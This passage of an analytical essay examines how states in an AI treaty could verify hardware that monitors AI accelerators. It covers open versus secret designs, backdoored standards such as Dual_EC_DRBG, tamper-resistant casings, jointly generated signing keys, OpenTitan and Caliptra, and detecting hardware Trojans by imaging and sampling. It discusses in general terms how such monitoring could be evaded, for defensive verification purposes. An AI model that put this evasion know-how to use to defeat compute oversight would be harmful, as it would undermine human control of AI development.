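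Testers' motives matter too, because people who want to break a system test it better than people the vendor pays. When Sky encrypted the television channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students could no longer watch it legally, and they put a great deal of effort into breaking the encryption. For about 20 years, few outsiders examined the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine codes, and this obscurity let flaws accumulate. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology was largely ineffective by the time he wrote.

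### When the attackers have signed the treaty

The model's symmetry depends on secrecy slowing testers and attackers equally. Under a treaty, secrecy would slow attackers less, because the most dangerous ones are A and B, who will have negotiated the design and will own devices built to it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* that participating states will presumably know how chip production is overseen, so the main effect of publishing the oversight rules is to allow independent scrutiny. The same reasoning applies to the device itself. Even without a treaty, TETRA's secrecy seems to have hindered testers more than the strongest attackers. In slides for a talk on their findings, Meijer and Bokslag (2023) judged that top-tier adversaries probably had the specifications already, through manufacturers in their own countries or by theft.

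Anderson's formula gives a rough idea of the loss. As an invented example, with K again equal to 1, suppose the designers spend 10,000 hours testing with full access, outsiders spend 40,000 hours, and secrecy makes outsiders five times less effective.

| Who has the design | Effective hours of testing | Hours an attacking state needs to find a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 50,000 | 50,000 |
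| The designers only | 18,000 | 90,000 |
| The designers and the attacking state | 18,000 | 18,000 |

Copy-protection vendors reasonably hoped for the middle row. If the attacker really is shut out, a well-tested secret design can be the best of the three. But a state that is party to the treaty belongs in the bottom row, where secrecy only excludes helpful testers. The effect could be worse than the table suggests, since confidentiality agreements and legal threats may keep outsiders away altogether.

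Publishing the design would also give it to companies and criminals, some of whom might want to cheat without either government's help. But they have fewer resources than a state, so a device that can withstand B's best engineers should withstand them too.

### Publishing the reasons as well

A published design can still hide something. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. The standard gave their values but did not explain where they came from.

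In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and the same Niels Ferguson who had looked at HDCP, pointed out what this could mean. There is a number e for which

P = e × Q

in the arithmetic of the curve. Anyone who knew e could observe a small amount of the generator's output and predict everything that followed. Whoever chose the points could have picked e first and kept it, but nobody else could work it out from P and Q with any realistic amount of computing. Reviewers could therefore read every line of the standard and still not know whether someone had a spare key.

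The method stayed in the standard for years after this warning, and RSA Security, a well-known American company, made it the default in one of its products. In 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST then told people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Aarne and Petrie mention the case only as speculation. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA had e, but a standard that leaves this in doubt for years has failed.

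The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that AES replaced, looked just as suspicious. IBM designed it in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and neither explained how the numbers in its substitution tables were chosen. Many cryptographers suspected a trapdoor. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small differences between messages affect their encrypted versions. DES resisted it remarkably well, and seemingly harmless changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith of IBM later confirmed that the designers had known about the technique in 1974, had chosen the tables to defeat it, and had kept quiet to avoid revealing it.

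So the unexplained numbers were there to protect users, at least against that attack. The tables offered less protection against linear cryptanalysis, an attack Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. The key was also too short. The NSA had persuaded IBM that 56 bits were enough, and in 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days.

DES in 1980 and Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 both had complete specifications containing numbers that nobody had explained, and the NSA had been involved in both. The numbers in DES made it stronger and those in Dual_EC_DRBG probably made it weaker, but a careful reader could not have told this from the specifications alone. The reasons for each design choice in a treaty device therefore have to be public too. Aarne and Petrie recommend that an international review demand a detailed justification of every design decision, on the grounds that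 a choice made for an ulterior motive will be hard to defend against the alternatives.

Daemen and Rijmen did much of this for AES. They published the criteria behind their substitution table and added that anyone who suspected a trapdoor could replace the table. An even simpler method works for a number that is supposed to be arbitrary. A and B each choose a random number in secret, publish a digest that commits them to it, and then reveal both numbers and combine them. Neither can bias the result, and state C can check the arithmetic.

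A designer's stated reason for a choice still needs checking. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2014 that a designer can try innocent-looking recipes until one yields the numbers he wants, then present that recipe as the natural choice. Explaining a design can also expose a state's secret methods. A full explanation of DES in 1977 would have disclosed one of the NSA's best techniques, and the NSA withheld Skipjack partly for a similar reason. A and B would do better to choose components they can justify from the open literature, even if each has cleverer designs that it keeps secret.

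### A state that finds a flaw may keep it

The case for openness assumes that people who find flaws report them. The most capable reviewers of a treaty device will probably work for A's and B's intelligence services, and they may prefer to say nothing. Anderson noted that the US government wanted vendors of some products to report vulnerabilities to it first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while. The possibility that reviewers will stay silent is the strongest objection to relying on openness, because publication could help both states find ways to cheat while everyone else believes the device is sound.

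Suppose that A's experts find a flaw. If A reports it, both states get the repair and A gives up a chance to cheat. If A keeps it, A can cheat, but B may find the same flaw and do likewise. A simple condition, which is the author's own illustration and not a result from the literature, captures the choice. Disclosure pays A if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that B also finds the flaw, L is A's loss if B cheats, and G is A's gain from cheating. If L is 100 and G is 30, A should report the flaw when p is above 30%.

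If G is as large as L, A never gains by reporting, however likely B is to find the flaw, because p cannot exceed 1. Disclosure therefore makes sense only for a state that fears its rival's secret training run more than it wants one of its own. That may well be true of a state that signed the treaty sincerely, but not of one that signed to slow its rival down.

Studies of ordinary software give some evidence about p. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and disclose about 6% of a stockpile of secret vulnerabilities within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using a different dataset that same year, put the annual rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. For disclosure to be worthwhile, A's loss would have to be about 17 times its gain if p is 6%, or five times if p is 20%.

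These rates are probably too low for a treaty device, because a rival intelligence service would be studying the same small design with complete documentation. The chance that B finds the same flaw as A also accumulates, reaching about 46% after ten years at 6% a year. That chance would be much lower for a device with many rare flaws, because B would probably find a different one. Reporting a single flaw would then do little to protect A, which is another reason to keep the design small.

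B might also learn of the flaw through theft. According to *The Washington Post*, the NSA used a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had taken the tool. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. The following month, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals. The United States has blamed North Korea for the attack. An agency will therefore underestimate p if it considers only the skill of its rival's engineers.

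### Bounties and independent reviewers

The usual reply is to pay other people to look for flaws. Aarne and Petrie want bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, for both the device and the production process. They also propose giving researchers randomly selected devices to attack, and rewarding authorized teams, including intelligence agencies, that compromise production.

An outside researcher has no data center in which to cheat, so G is what an intelligence service would pay him for the flaw. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought flaws for resale to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for one kind of Android vulnerability, while Apple's new top bounty for a flaw in its own phones was $1 million. A state that hoped to train a decisive AI in secret could outbid any plausible bounty, but it could not be certain that nobody else would find the same flaw and collect the reward.

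Bounties leave fewer flaws for anyone to keep secret, but they don't make A more honest, at least under the simple condition above. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an outsider will report the flaw before either state uses it. That halves both A's expected gain from cheating and the expected harm from B, so A's preference stays the same. Bounties may still deter some cheating, because a long training run takes months and a repair halfway through could expose it.

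Independent reviewers can help only if the states can't manage them too closely. The Clipper reviewers had a short timetable and examined a component their host had chosen, while Blaze chose what to examine and could publish the result. For a treaty device, A, B and third states could each nominate reviewers without the others being able to veto them, and all the reviewers would have access to the whole system.

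National law may interfere with the reporting of flaws. Since 2021 China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the government within two days, and the United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws its agencies find. A reviewer's report should therefore reach both states at the same time, with a fixed date for publication because vendors delay repairs. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months to repair a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

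Even a prompt report is of limited use if the flaw is in the circuitry, because a software update may not fix it. HDCP's owners had nine years' warning before the master key appeared. Before they install anything, A and B would need to settle who will replace flawed chips, who will pay, and what happens to the agreement in the meantime.

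## Physical protection when the design is public

Kerckhoffs wrote about ciphers, and his principle may not apply to a metal casing. A casing has no equivalent of a cipher's enormous number of possible keys. Its strength comes from materials and alarms, and an engineer with the drawings can practice breaking into copies.

Hardware makers mostly disclose little about their physical protections. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices on sale with the top rating under the American standard for tamper-resistant casings, made by IBM and Private Machines. They found little public information about how any of these devices resists tampering. They think such secrecy is common because attackers have a bigger advantage against hardware than against ciphers.

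Under a treaty, the casing has to work against a state that has already taken several apart. Kerckhoffs's principle still helps if each device has a different secret, because taking one apart then reveals little about the others.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes a device hard to get into. Tamper evidence means an intruder leaves traces. Tamper response means the device reacts to an intrusion by erasing its keys or disabling itself. All three are older than computers. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his security textbook, mentions containers for paper keys that showed whether anyone had opened them, and an American wartime cipher machine fitted with charges to destroy it.

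Whether A needs tamper evidence or tamper response depends on what B has promised. According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough if the device only reports on past use. A promise about future use, such as a cap that the chip enforces, needs tamper response. B might not care about being caught, so the device has to disable the accelerator before B can remove the cap.

### How the protections work

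A conductive mesh is a thin electrical track that zigzags around the inside of the casing. A circuit measures the track continuously, and cutting the track changes the reading. Other sensors watch for abnormal temperature, voltage or radiation, which could indicate an attempt to get around the mesh. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one.

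The device keeps its keys in memory that loses its contents without power, so an alarm can erase them quickly by cutting the power. A battery must keep the sensors running when the machine is off. The device could also destroy the accelerator by releasing a stored electrical charge into it instead of blowing fuses.

Sensitive alarms can go off when no one is tampering with the device. An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40°C, so a device that erases itself in the cold may not survive ordinary shipping. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay and found that they arrived dead. If false alarms destroyed one accelerator in a thousand each year, a data center with 100,000 of them would lose 100. B would object to the losses and might suspect A of causing some of the alarms.

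A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret from random variation in manufacturing. For instance, no two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, and a circuit can measure those properties and calculate a key from them. The device doesn't have to store the key while it is off, and damage to the mesh changes the measurements, so the key is lost. A PUF needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless the device also has active sensors.

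Nobody has agreed on what to publish about a treaty device, but Kerckhoffs's principle suggests roughly this division:

| Protection | What the designers can publish | What must stay secret or be unique to one device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conductive mesh | The materials, the layers and the way the circuit measures them | The exact readings of each mesh, and its path if the factory can vary it |
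| Sensors | The types of sensor and the results of tests | Perhaps the alarm thresholds, though B could discover them by testing its own devices |
| Key erasure | The whole mechanism | The keys |
| PUF | The method of measurement and the calculation | The measurements and the key |

Giving each device unique secrets also forces an attacker to start again with each one. Suppose B wants to hide the work of 50,000 accelerators. If defeating each casing costs $10,000, the total is $500 million, which a determined state could pay. At $1 million each, the total is $50 billion.

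A secret shared by all the devices gives no such protection. Encrypting the firmware a chip needs can disable the chip after tampering, because losing the PUF key makes the firmware unreadable. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain the firmware only once, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, to use it on every chip.

### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 had the best-known casing whose design outsiders could read about. It was a secure coprocessor, a small sealed computer on a card that plugs into a larger one, and was used mainly in banking. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) traces it to Abyss, a 1980s IBM project that explored tamper-responding hardware as a defense against software piracy.

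IBM's engineers published papers on the physical protections of the IBM 4758 card. The University of Cambridge web page *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* draws on those papers to describe four overlapping conductive patterns in a plastic sheet, temperature and radiation sensors, and solid aluminum shielding. The page, last updated in November 2001, reports no known physical attack on the card. Anderson and his students at Cambridge tried hard to attack it between 2000 and 2005 but never worked out how to defeat the hardware.

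They did find flaws in the software. Most customers ran an IBM program that let the bank's computer send the card a set of commands, and some sequences of permitted commands made the card reveal PINs or keys. Anderson blames this largely on the need to stay compatible with older products. Even the best casing can't protect a key that the device will release in response to a command, so a treaty device should accept very few commands, and outsiders should be able to examine all of them.

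The 4758 shows that a manufacturer can describe a casing in some detail without making it easy to break, but its design was not fully open. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999) say in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that vendors commonly divide the security policy they submit for evaluation into public and proprietary parts. Anderson adds that the laboratories read the source code under non-disclosure agreements. The Cambridge group's failure is also limited evidence of security, because an intelligence agency that had succeeded would probably have told nobody.

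### What a Level 4 rating means

The 4758 was the first product to earn the top rating, Level 4, under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. The current version is FIPS 140-3. In NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), it keeps the four levels but leaves the physical details to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. Utimaco (2021), a company that sells such devices, summarizes the physical requirements of the older levels:

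- Level 1: production-grade equipment.
- Level 2: locks, or evidence of tampering.
- Level 3: detection and response when someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4: detection and response around the entire device, with safeguards against abnormal conditions such as extreme temperatures.

Only Level 4 comes close to what a treaty would need. Anderson describes a "huge gap" between Levels 3 and 4 in earlier versions of the standard, and says Level 3 devices were often easy for experts to attack.

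At Level 4, an independent laboratory tries to break in. At the time of the 4758, the rule was that the device must detect any penetration, but no sensor can detect an infinitely small hole. Smith and colleagues had to negotiate with the laboratory and NIST over the largest hole that could go undetected, which depended on the best drilling technology of the time. A and B would find that negotiation harder, because each might have better drilling tools than it was willing to admit, and a reason to propose a limit larger than the holes those tools could make.

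NIST also wrote the standard for different opponents, naming hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. The standard covers sensitive but unclassified information, and NIST warns that meeting it does not ensure that a device is secure. The operator is responsible for checking that the security is adequate. That is sensible for a bank, which wants its keys to be safe, but in B's data center the operator is the likely attacker and has unlimited access.

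IBM designed the 4758 to resist well-funded teams of specialists. But Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current casings, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. In 2025 researchers demonstrated physical attacks on commercial confidential-computing systems, which vendors sell as a way to keep data private from whoever operates the machine.

### Why nobody can prove that a casing works

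Level 4 required much stronger evidence about the 4758's software than about its casing. Smith and colleagues had to write a mathematical model of how the software behaved, define what "secure" meant in that model, and prove that the device would stay secure. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The result was longer and more complex than two doctoral theses. The laboratory tested the casing by trying as many attacks as it could.

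A proof is possible for software because its instructions determine what it does, and a small program has few enough to model completely. There is no complete list of the ways to cut, heat or scan a physical object, and someone may invent a new one next year. Materials also vary. *Tamper Resistance* gives the example of memory chips, which can keep traces of erased data. A device may pass a test for this and then fail it when built with the same make of chip bought a year later, because the manufacturer had no reason to keep that property constant.

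Proofs about software have limits too, since they cover only what is in the model. The proof for the 4758 covered the software that controlled the card and loaded other programs onto it. The Cambridge group found flaws in the banking commands, which ran on top of that software.

Because of this difference, Aarne and Petrie think states could adapt existing software and processor designs and check them afterwards, but may need to design a new enclosure together. They reason that hardware security is a less established science and that existing products may not be good enough for a treaty.

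Heat is another reason to design a new enclosure. The 4758's designers had difficulty getting heat out of its sealed package, even though it contained only a 486, a personal-computer processor from around 1990. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the devices that someone still has to design and manufacture.

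If the states can't work together on one enclosure, Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one inside another, with each bloc of countries making its own layer. A weakness that A hid in its layer would be of little use, because B's layer would still protect the chips. Alternatively, A could make the enclosures for B's chips and B could make those for A's. Both would have a strong motive to make them well, and B could limit the danger from a backdoor by keeping A's people away from the installed chips. This exchange would not work for the processor inside the enclosure, since A could hide a flaw there that restricted B's chips.

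### A sealed device can't be opened and then used

When someone penetrates a 4758, Anderson says, it "becomes a door-stop". A wants a casing that does this, but such a casing also prevents B from looking inside a device before relying on it. B can open one device and find nothing wrong, but that device is then useless, and B still hasn't examined the others. A has the same problem if it later suspects that B has altered something.

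A FIPS certificate applies to a design, so it doesn't show that a particular device is genuine and untouched. Smith and colleagues complained that the standard required no method for showing this about a device fresh out of the box, though they had added one to the 4758.

One remedy is to take apart a random sample of devices and compare them with the published design. Sampling is good at catching a large batch of rigged devices but can easily miss a handful. That could be serious because, as Aarne and Petrie note, stealing a powerful model might require compromising only one device. Sampling at the factory also can't reveal tampering after delivery.

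Visible seals can help reveal tampering after delivery. Petrie and Aarne think the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data center's accelerators unnoticed. A seal provides no evidence about what was inside when inspectors attached it, so a device rigged at the factory could still have an intact seal.

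Inspectors can return at random times to check the seals, but B then has to let A's people in repeatedly and is still unsupervised between visits. Aarne and Petrie propose that the devices log when they are on and off, and that B must explain any gaps. This would make secret tampering harder, although the logs come from the same devices that A suspects.

Cameras can cover the time between visits, but they can't show what happens inside the casing. B will also want to be sure the pictures reveal nothing about its work. Most data centers already have cameras, but A would probably not rely on those that B controls. A new camera would be one more device that both states have to trust.

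### Who creates the root key

Even if nobody has tampered with a device, A needs a way to verify that it is one of the agreed devices. Each 4758 generated its own first secret inside the casing, from a hardware source of random numbers, so breaking one card would not expose the keys of any other. A treaty device could do the same, and nobody, including the manufacturer, would need to know its key. But outsiders could recognize a genuine 4758 only because IBM also established a root certificate at the factory. Neither state will want the other to hold the private key behind such a certificate.

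A and B could create that root key together without either ever holding all of it. The simplified example below is based on Schnorr signatures, a standard type of digital signature, and uses the same kind of curve arithmetic as Dual_EC_DRBG. G is a public point on the curve, and nobody can feasibly work out the number a from a × G.

1. A chooses a secret number a, and B chooses a secret number b, each on its own equipment.
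2. They exchange digests of a × G and b × G and then reveal the points themselves, so that neither can make its choice after seeing the other's.
3. They add the points to get the joint public key, K = (a + b) × G. The private key is a + b, which nobody ever calculates.

Suppose that a new device has passed both states' tests, and they want to sign a certificate for its public key. A picks a fresh random number r, and B picks t. They exchange digests and then the points r × G and t × G, as before, and add the points to get R. Both then calculate c, a digest of R, K and the certificate. A sends r + c × a, B sends t + c × b, and the sum of the two is s. Anyone can test the signature by checking that

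s × G = R + c × K

An example with small numbers shows why this works. Let a = 20, b = 33, r = 15, t = 40 and c = 7. A sends 15 + 7 × 20 = 155 and B sends 40 + 7 × 33 = 271, so s = 155 + 271 = 426. The other side of the test corresponds to (15 + 40) + 7 × (20 + 33), which is also 426. B can't calculate a from 155 because it doesn't know r. Real secrets would have more than 70 digits.

Neither state A nor state B can certify a fake device alone, and state C can check the certificate without trusting either one. A and B could still deceive C by colluding. The signature also doesn't prove that their tests were good enough to catch a rigged device.

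Banks used to split the master keys for their security modules between departments, which then combined the parts in the machine. According to *Tamper Resistance*, managers often gave all the parts to the maintenance engineer to save effort. In the scheme above, the two secrets never come together, so an engineer never has that opportunity, but each state still has to guard its own number. If either state loses its number and has no backup, nobody can sign with the joint key again.

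If B withdraws from the agreement, existing certificates remain valid, and installed devices can keep signing reports if B leaves them running. But no new device can get a certificate. If firmware updates also need the joint signature, those stop too, and B could prevent a flaw from being fixed by refusing to sign.

The states could give each certificate an expiry date, perhaps a year after signing. After a withdrawal, reports from B's data centers would gradually become invalid as the certificates expired, and A would treat those sites as unchecked. Expiry should invalidate only the reports. If it also disabled the accelerators, A could shut down B's data centers by withdrawing from the agreement.

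The scheme could instead give C a share as well and let any two of the three states sign. Repairs could then continue after one state left. But A and C could also approve an update that B had never examined, so B would probably insist on a right to reject updates in its own data centers. That right would restore some of the veto that C's share removed.

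## From a published design to the chip in the machine

A joint signature on a chip's certificate is only as reliable as the tests that A and B ran before signing. An open design is a published set of files, and A and B can't confirm that a chip matches those files just by reading them. A chip is a verified device only if each state has its own evidence that the circuits match the files and that nobody has altered the circuits since. Many companies help turn the files into a finished chip, and a treaty's members may not trust all of them.

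### Seven steps from text to silicon

Chip designers first write a source description, in something like a programming language, of what each circuit does on every tick of the chip's clock. Software tools translate it into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that store a digit or combine a few signals. Other tools place the cells and route the wires to produce the layout, a set of drawings for the layers of the chip. A mask shop transfers the drawings onto glass plates called masks, and the foundry (the factory that makes the chip) shines light through them to print the pattern on a disc of silicon. Another plant cuts up the disc and seals each chip in a package. Finally, someone tests the chip and gives it a cryptographic identity.

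| Step | Who could change the result | Evidence the other state could demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source description | A designer, or anyone who can edit the code | The code and its full history, the tests, and the reasons for each choice |
| Design tools | The tools' vendor, or the engineer who runs them | A check of the resulting circuit against the source, using a different tool |
| Layout | The layout team, or a supplier of ready-made blocks | The layout file, with a digest that both states record before manufacture |
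| Masks | The mask shop or the foundry | Inspection of the masks against the agreed layout |
| Fabrication | The foundry's staff | Observers in the factory, and images of finished chips |
| Packaging | The packaging plant | X-rays, dissection of samples, and sealed shipping |
| Key loading | Whoever runs the test machines | Keys that the chip generates itself, and a certificate that both states sign |

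Everything up to the layout is a file, so A and B can run the same tools on the same source and compare digests of the output. If the digests match, neither state's engineers have slipped anything in. But the tools themselves might still be at fault. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a rigged compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. It added a hidden password to one program and copied the trick into new versions of itself, so anyone who read the source code of either would find nothing wrong. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA sell most of the world's advanced chip-design tools. B would therefore want to write its own tool for checking the circuit against the source, which is easier than writing one that produces the circuit.

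Digests are much less useful from the masks onward. Foundries distort the shapes on a mask to make them print correctly, so the mask doesn't look quite like the layout. After that, the evidence is physical. Specialists call a malicious change to a circuit a hardware Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes adding circuits during fabrication as the most versatile form of this threat, though challenging for both attackers and defenders. In that project, four competing teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to fix vulnerable layouts before manufacture while three experts kept attacking the layouts.

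### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that Google has spent seven years developing with partners. The nonprofit company lowRISC, in Cambridge, England, hosts the project. According to OpenTitan's published timeline, the chipmaker Nuvoton began making production chips from the project's first design, Earl Grey, in February 2025. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks on sale contained the chips, and that Google expected to install them in its own data centers later that year. In July, OpenTitan (2026) described Earl Grey as in mass production and said that work on a successor was due to continue in public through the first half of 2027.

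Anyone may buy an OpenTitan chip or have one made. That would help B, which could send the published design to a foundry it trusts, but A would then have to worry about B's foundry. Earl Grey also lets a buyer take control of the chip's firmware, so the buyer needs no co-signature from the supplier and decides when to update. B would like this for its own data centers. A could accept it as long as the chip's attestations accurately identified the running firmware.

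The source is public, but some of the know-how is reserved for paying members. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026) describes three paid tiers, of which the higher two get the documents on integration and security certification. Only the top tier gets early reports of vulnerabilities and the checklists for sending a finished design to the foundry. This is a sensible way to pay the engineers on a commercial project, but in a treaty it would mean that companies in A could learn of a flaw before B's government did.

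Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes physical attacks on OpenTitan engineering samples and production chips at a certified German laboratory, using lasers and measurements of the chips' emissions. The test programs are public, so a laboratory in B could repeat the measurements, which is much better than having to accept a certificate. But the write-up gives few details of what the attacks achieved, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* presents the laboratory as the project's security testing partner. The tests concerned how well the chip resists attack, so a chip could do well on them and still contain a circuit that isn't in the published source.

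Caliptra is a root of trust that chipmakers build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an AI accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia established it in 2022. According to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), each release comes with its code, documentation, tests and validation results, and outside firms carry out formal verification, checking mathematically that a circuit has certain properties. The complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and protecting keys.

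That is tiny compared with an accelerator but large by the standard of Anderson's argument for small designs. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells software for finding security flaws in chips, counted more than 300,000 lines of source code and claimed that its tool had found 10 critical problems and over 50 high-priority ones. These claims come from a vendor's advertisement and may not hold up. But Caspia could run the analysis because the source code was public, and Caliptra's engineers can check the findings.

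Anyone can contribute to Caliptra, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), slides from the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. All four companies are American. B could copy the code and change it freely, but A would then have to review B's version from the beginning.

The number of Caliptra chips in use is harder to establish. The CHIPS Alliance specification describes Caliptra as a commitment for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, which is a statement of plans. In October 2026 PUFsecurity (2026), a supplier of chip components, said that its technology was already in Caliptra products from ASPEED, a maker of server-management chips. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* reports that the chip-technology company Rambus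 is shipping a root of trust that works alongside an unmodified Caliptra core. These announcements are good evidence that companies are adopting the design, but they don't include a count of chips in service.

Caliptra's developers are also working on who controls a chip's identity. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists an October conference session, by engineers from Google and AMD, on a specification that lets data-center operators install their own identity certificates instead of relying on the vendor's. The chip uses its existing attested identity to prove that a new key belongs to it, so a state that suspected the factory of copying the original secret would still need evidence about how the chip got that secret.

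### The parts that stay closed

A Caliptra chip can get its identifying secret, its permanent memory, and the randomness for its keys from a single proprietary component, such as the one PUFsecurity sells. In slides on Caliptra, Microsoft (2025) counts the gates in the "digital side" of the random-number generator. The other side is an analog circuit, which works with continuously varying signals instead of ones and zeros, and Caliptra's source code doesn't describe it. OpenTitan's public code includes a model of how its analog part behaves, but not the circuit itself.

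Keeping these parts closed is a problem because someone who rigged the source of randomness could predict the chip's keys, much as someone with the backdoor to Dual_EC_DRBG could predict its output. Statistical tests of the output would probably not detect the rigging. A and B would need to see the analog circuit, and could also mix in their own random numbers when the chip first creates its keys.

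Foundries withhold more information. To draw a layout, engineers need the foundry's standard cells and its rules for what it can print. The foundry shares these with customers under confidentiality agreements because they reveal a good deal about its manufacturing process. A complete layout contains those cells, so the owner of an "open" chip usually can't publish it. One exception is a 130-nanometer process, a technology from the early 2000s, for which Google and SkyWater, an American foundry, released the design data in 2020. For a modern chip, A and B might persuade the foundry to show the layout to experts from both states, but State C would then have to trust what they reported.

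The machine settings, the chemical recipes and the order of hundreds of manufacturing steps are also secret. A treaty doesn't necessarily need them, since different recipes can produce the same circuit. But without them, observers in a factory may have trouble telling a normal adjustment from a suspicious one.

### What a proof assumes

Formal proof is the strongest evidence available for the early steps. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another). Aarne and Petrie describe seL4, OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising models for an open treaty device.

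In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced a computer-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel did exactly what the kernel's specification required. The proof rules out whole classes of programming error, including ones that testers didn't think of. For example, if the proof's assumptions hold, no sequence of requests can make the kernel crash.

The first proof assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of low-level code and the code that starts the machine were all correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the compiled program matched the C code. Researchers also proved that seL4, when suitably configured, stops one program from reading another's data, though the proof doesn't cover leaks through the timing of operations. Every version assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes.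 If B's processor contains a hardware Trojan, that assumption is false and the proof doesn't apply to B's machine, even if the software is unchanged.

Formal verification, as in Caliptra, can show that the circuit defined by the source description never releases a key under certain conditions, but the chip has that property only if every later step preserved it.

### Photographing the finished chip

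The most direct way to check those later steps is to take a chip apart and compare it with the layout. Endres Puschner and colleagues tried this on chips from four manufacturing generations: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, where a smaller number means a newer process and finer detail. *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's 2023 account of the study, describes their method.

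The researchers had both the finished chips and the layouts because one of them, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips for his doctorate. They couldn't alter a chip after manufacture, so Moos altered the layouts instead, which created the same mismatch as if a factory had changed the chips. The rest of the team then had to find 40 such changes without knowing what or where they were. They exposed the lowest layers of each chip, took several thousand electron-microscope images, lined these up with the layout, and had an algorithm compare the two cell by cell.

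They found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three on the 28-nanometer chip and none on the three older processes. The algorithm also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000.

Newer chips are harder to check because the microscope has to resolve smaller features and because dirt hides more of them. At 28 nanometers, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers worked without a clean room or a microscope designed for imaging chips, and thought both would help, so their misses may partly reflect their equipment. But the 28-nanometer process was more than ten years old when they published, and the best accelerators are made with processes several generations newer.

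Larger chips would also produce more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the algorithm would wrongly flag about 330,000 cells in a billion-cell accelerator. Each would need a second look, and A and B might disagree about what they saw. A root of trust of Caliptra's size would produce perhaps 500 flags, which a small team could check.

This favors putting the monitoring processor on a separate chip, like Earl Grey. Its makers could then choose an old manufacturing process, so that microscopes can image the chip well. A block inside the accelerator, like Caliptra, has to be made with the same process as the accelerator. The drawback of a separate chip is that the wires between it and the accelerator need protection.

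Two limits would remain even with better microscopes. First, researchers have published subtler modifications, and according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), detecting them by imaging is extremely difficult in practice for large designs on advanced processes. The paper also warns that building a detector into the chip would not solve the problem, because the factory could alter the detector. Second, the Bochum team compared images with a layout, not with the source description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the full comparison, from a scanned chip back to its source, as an unsolved research problem.

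### Examining one chip in a thousand

Imaging destroys the chip, so A and B can only do it to a sample. Suppose they examine each chip with probability p, and that n chips have been secretly altered. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If n chips are altered and each has a probability p of being examined, the chance that they all escape examination is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the rate Aarne and Petrie suggest, one in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one is about 10% for 100 altered chips, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. In a footnote, they correctly give 63% but describe their formula as the probability that none of the altered chips is sampled, which is 37%.

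The formula assumes that an examiner always recognizes an altered chip. If the examiner succeeds only with probability d, the chance becomes

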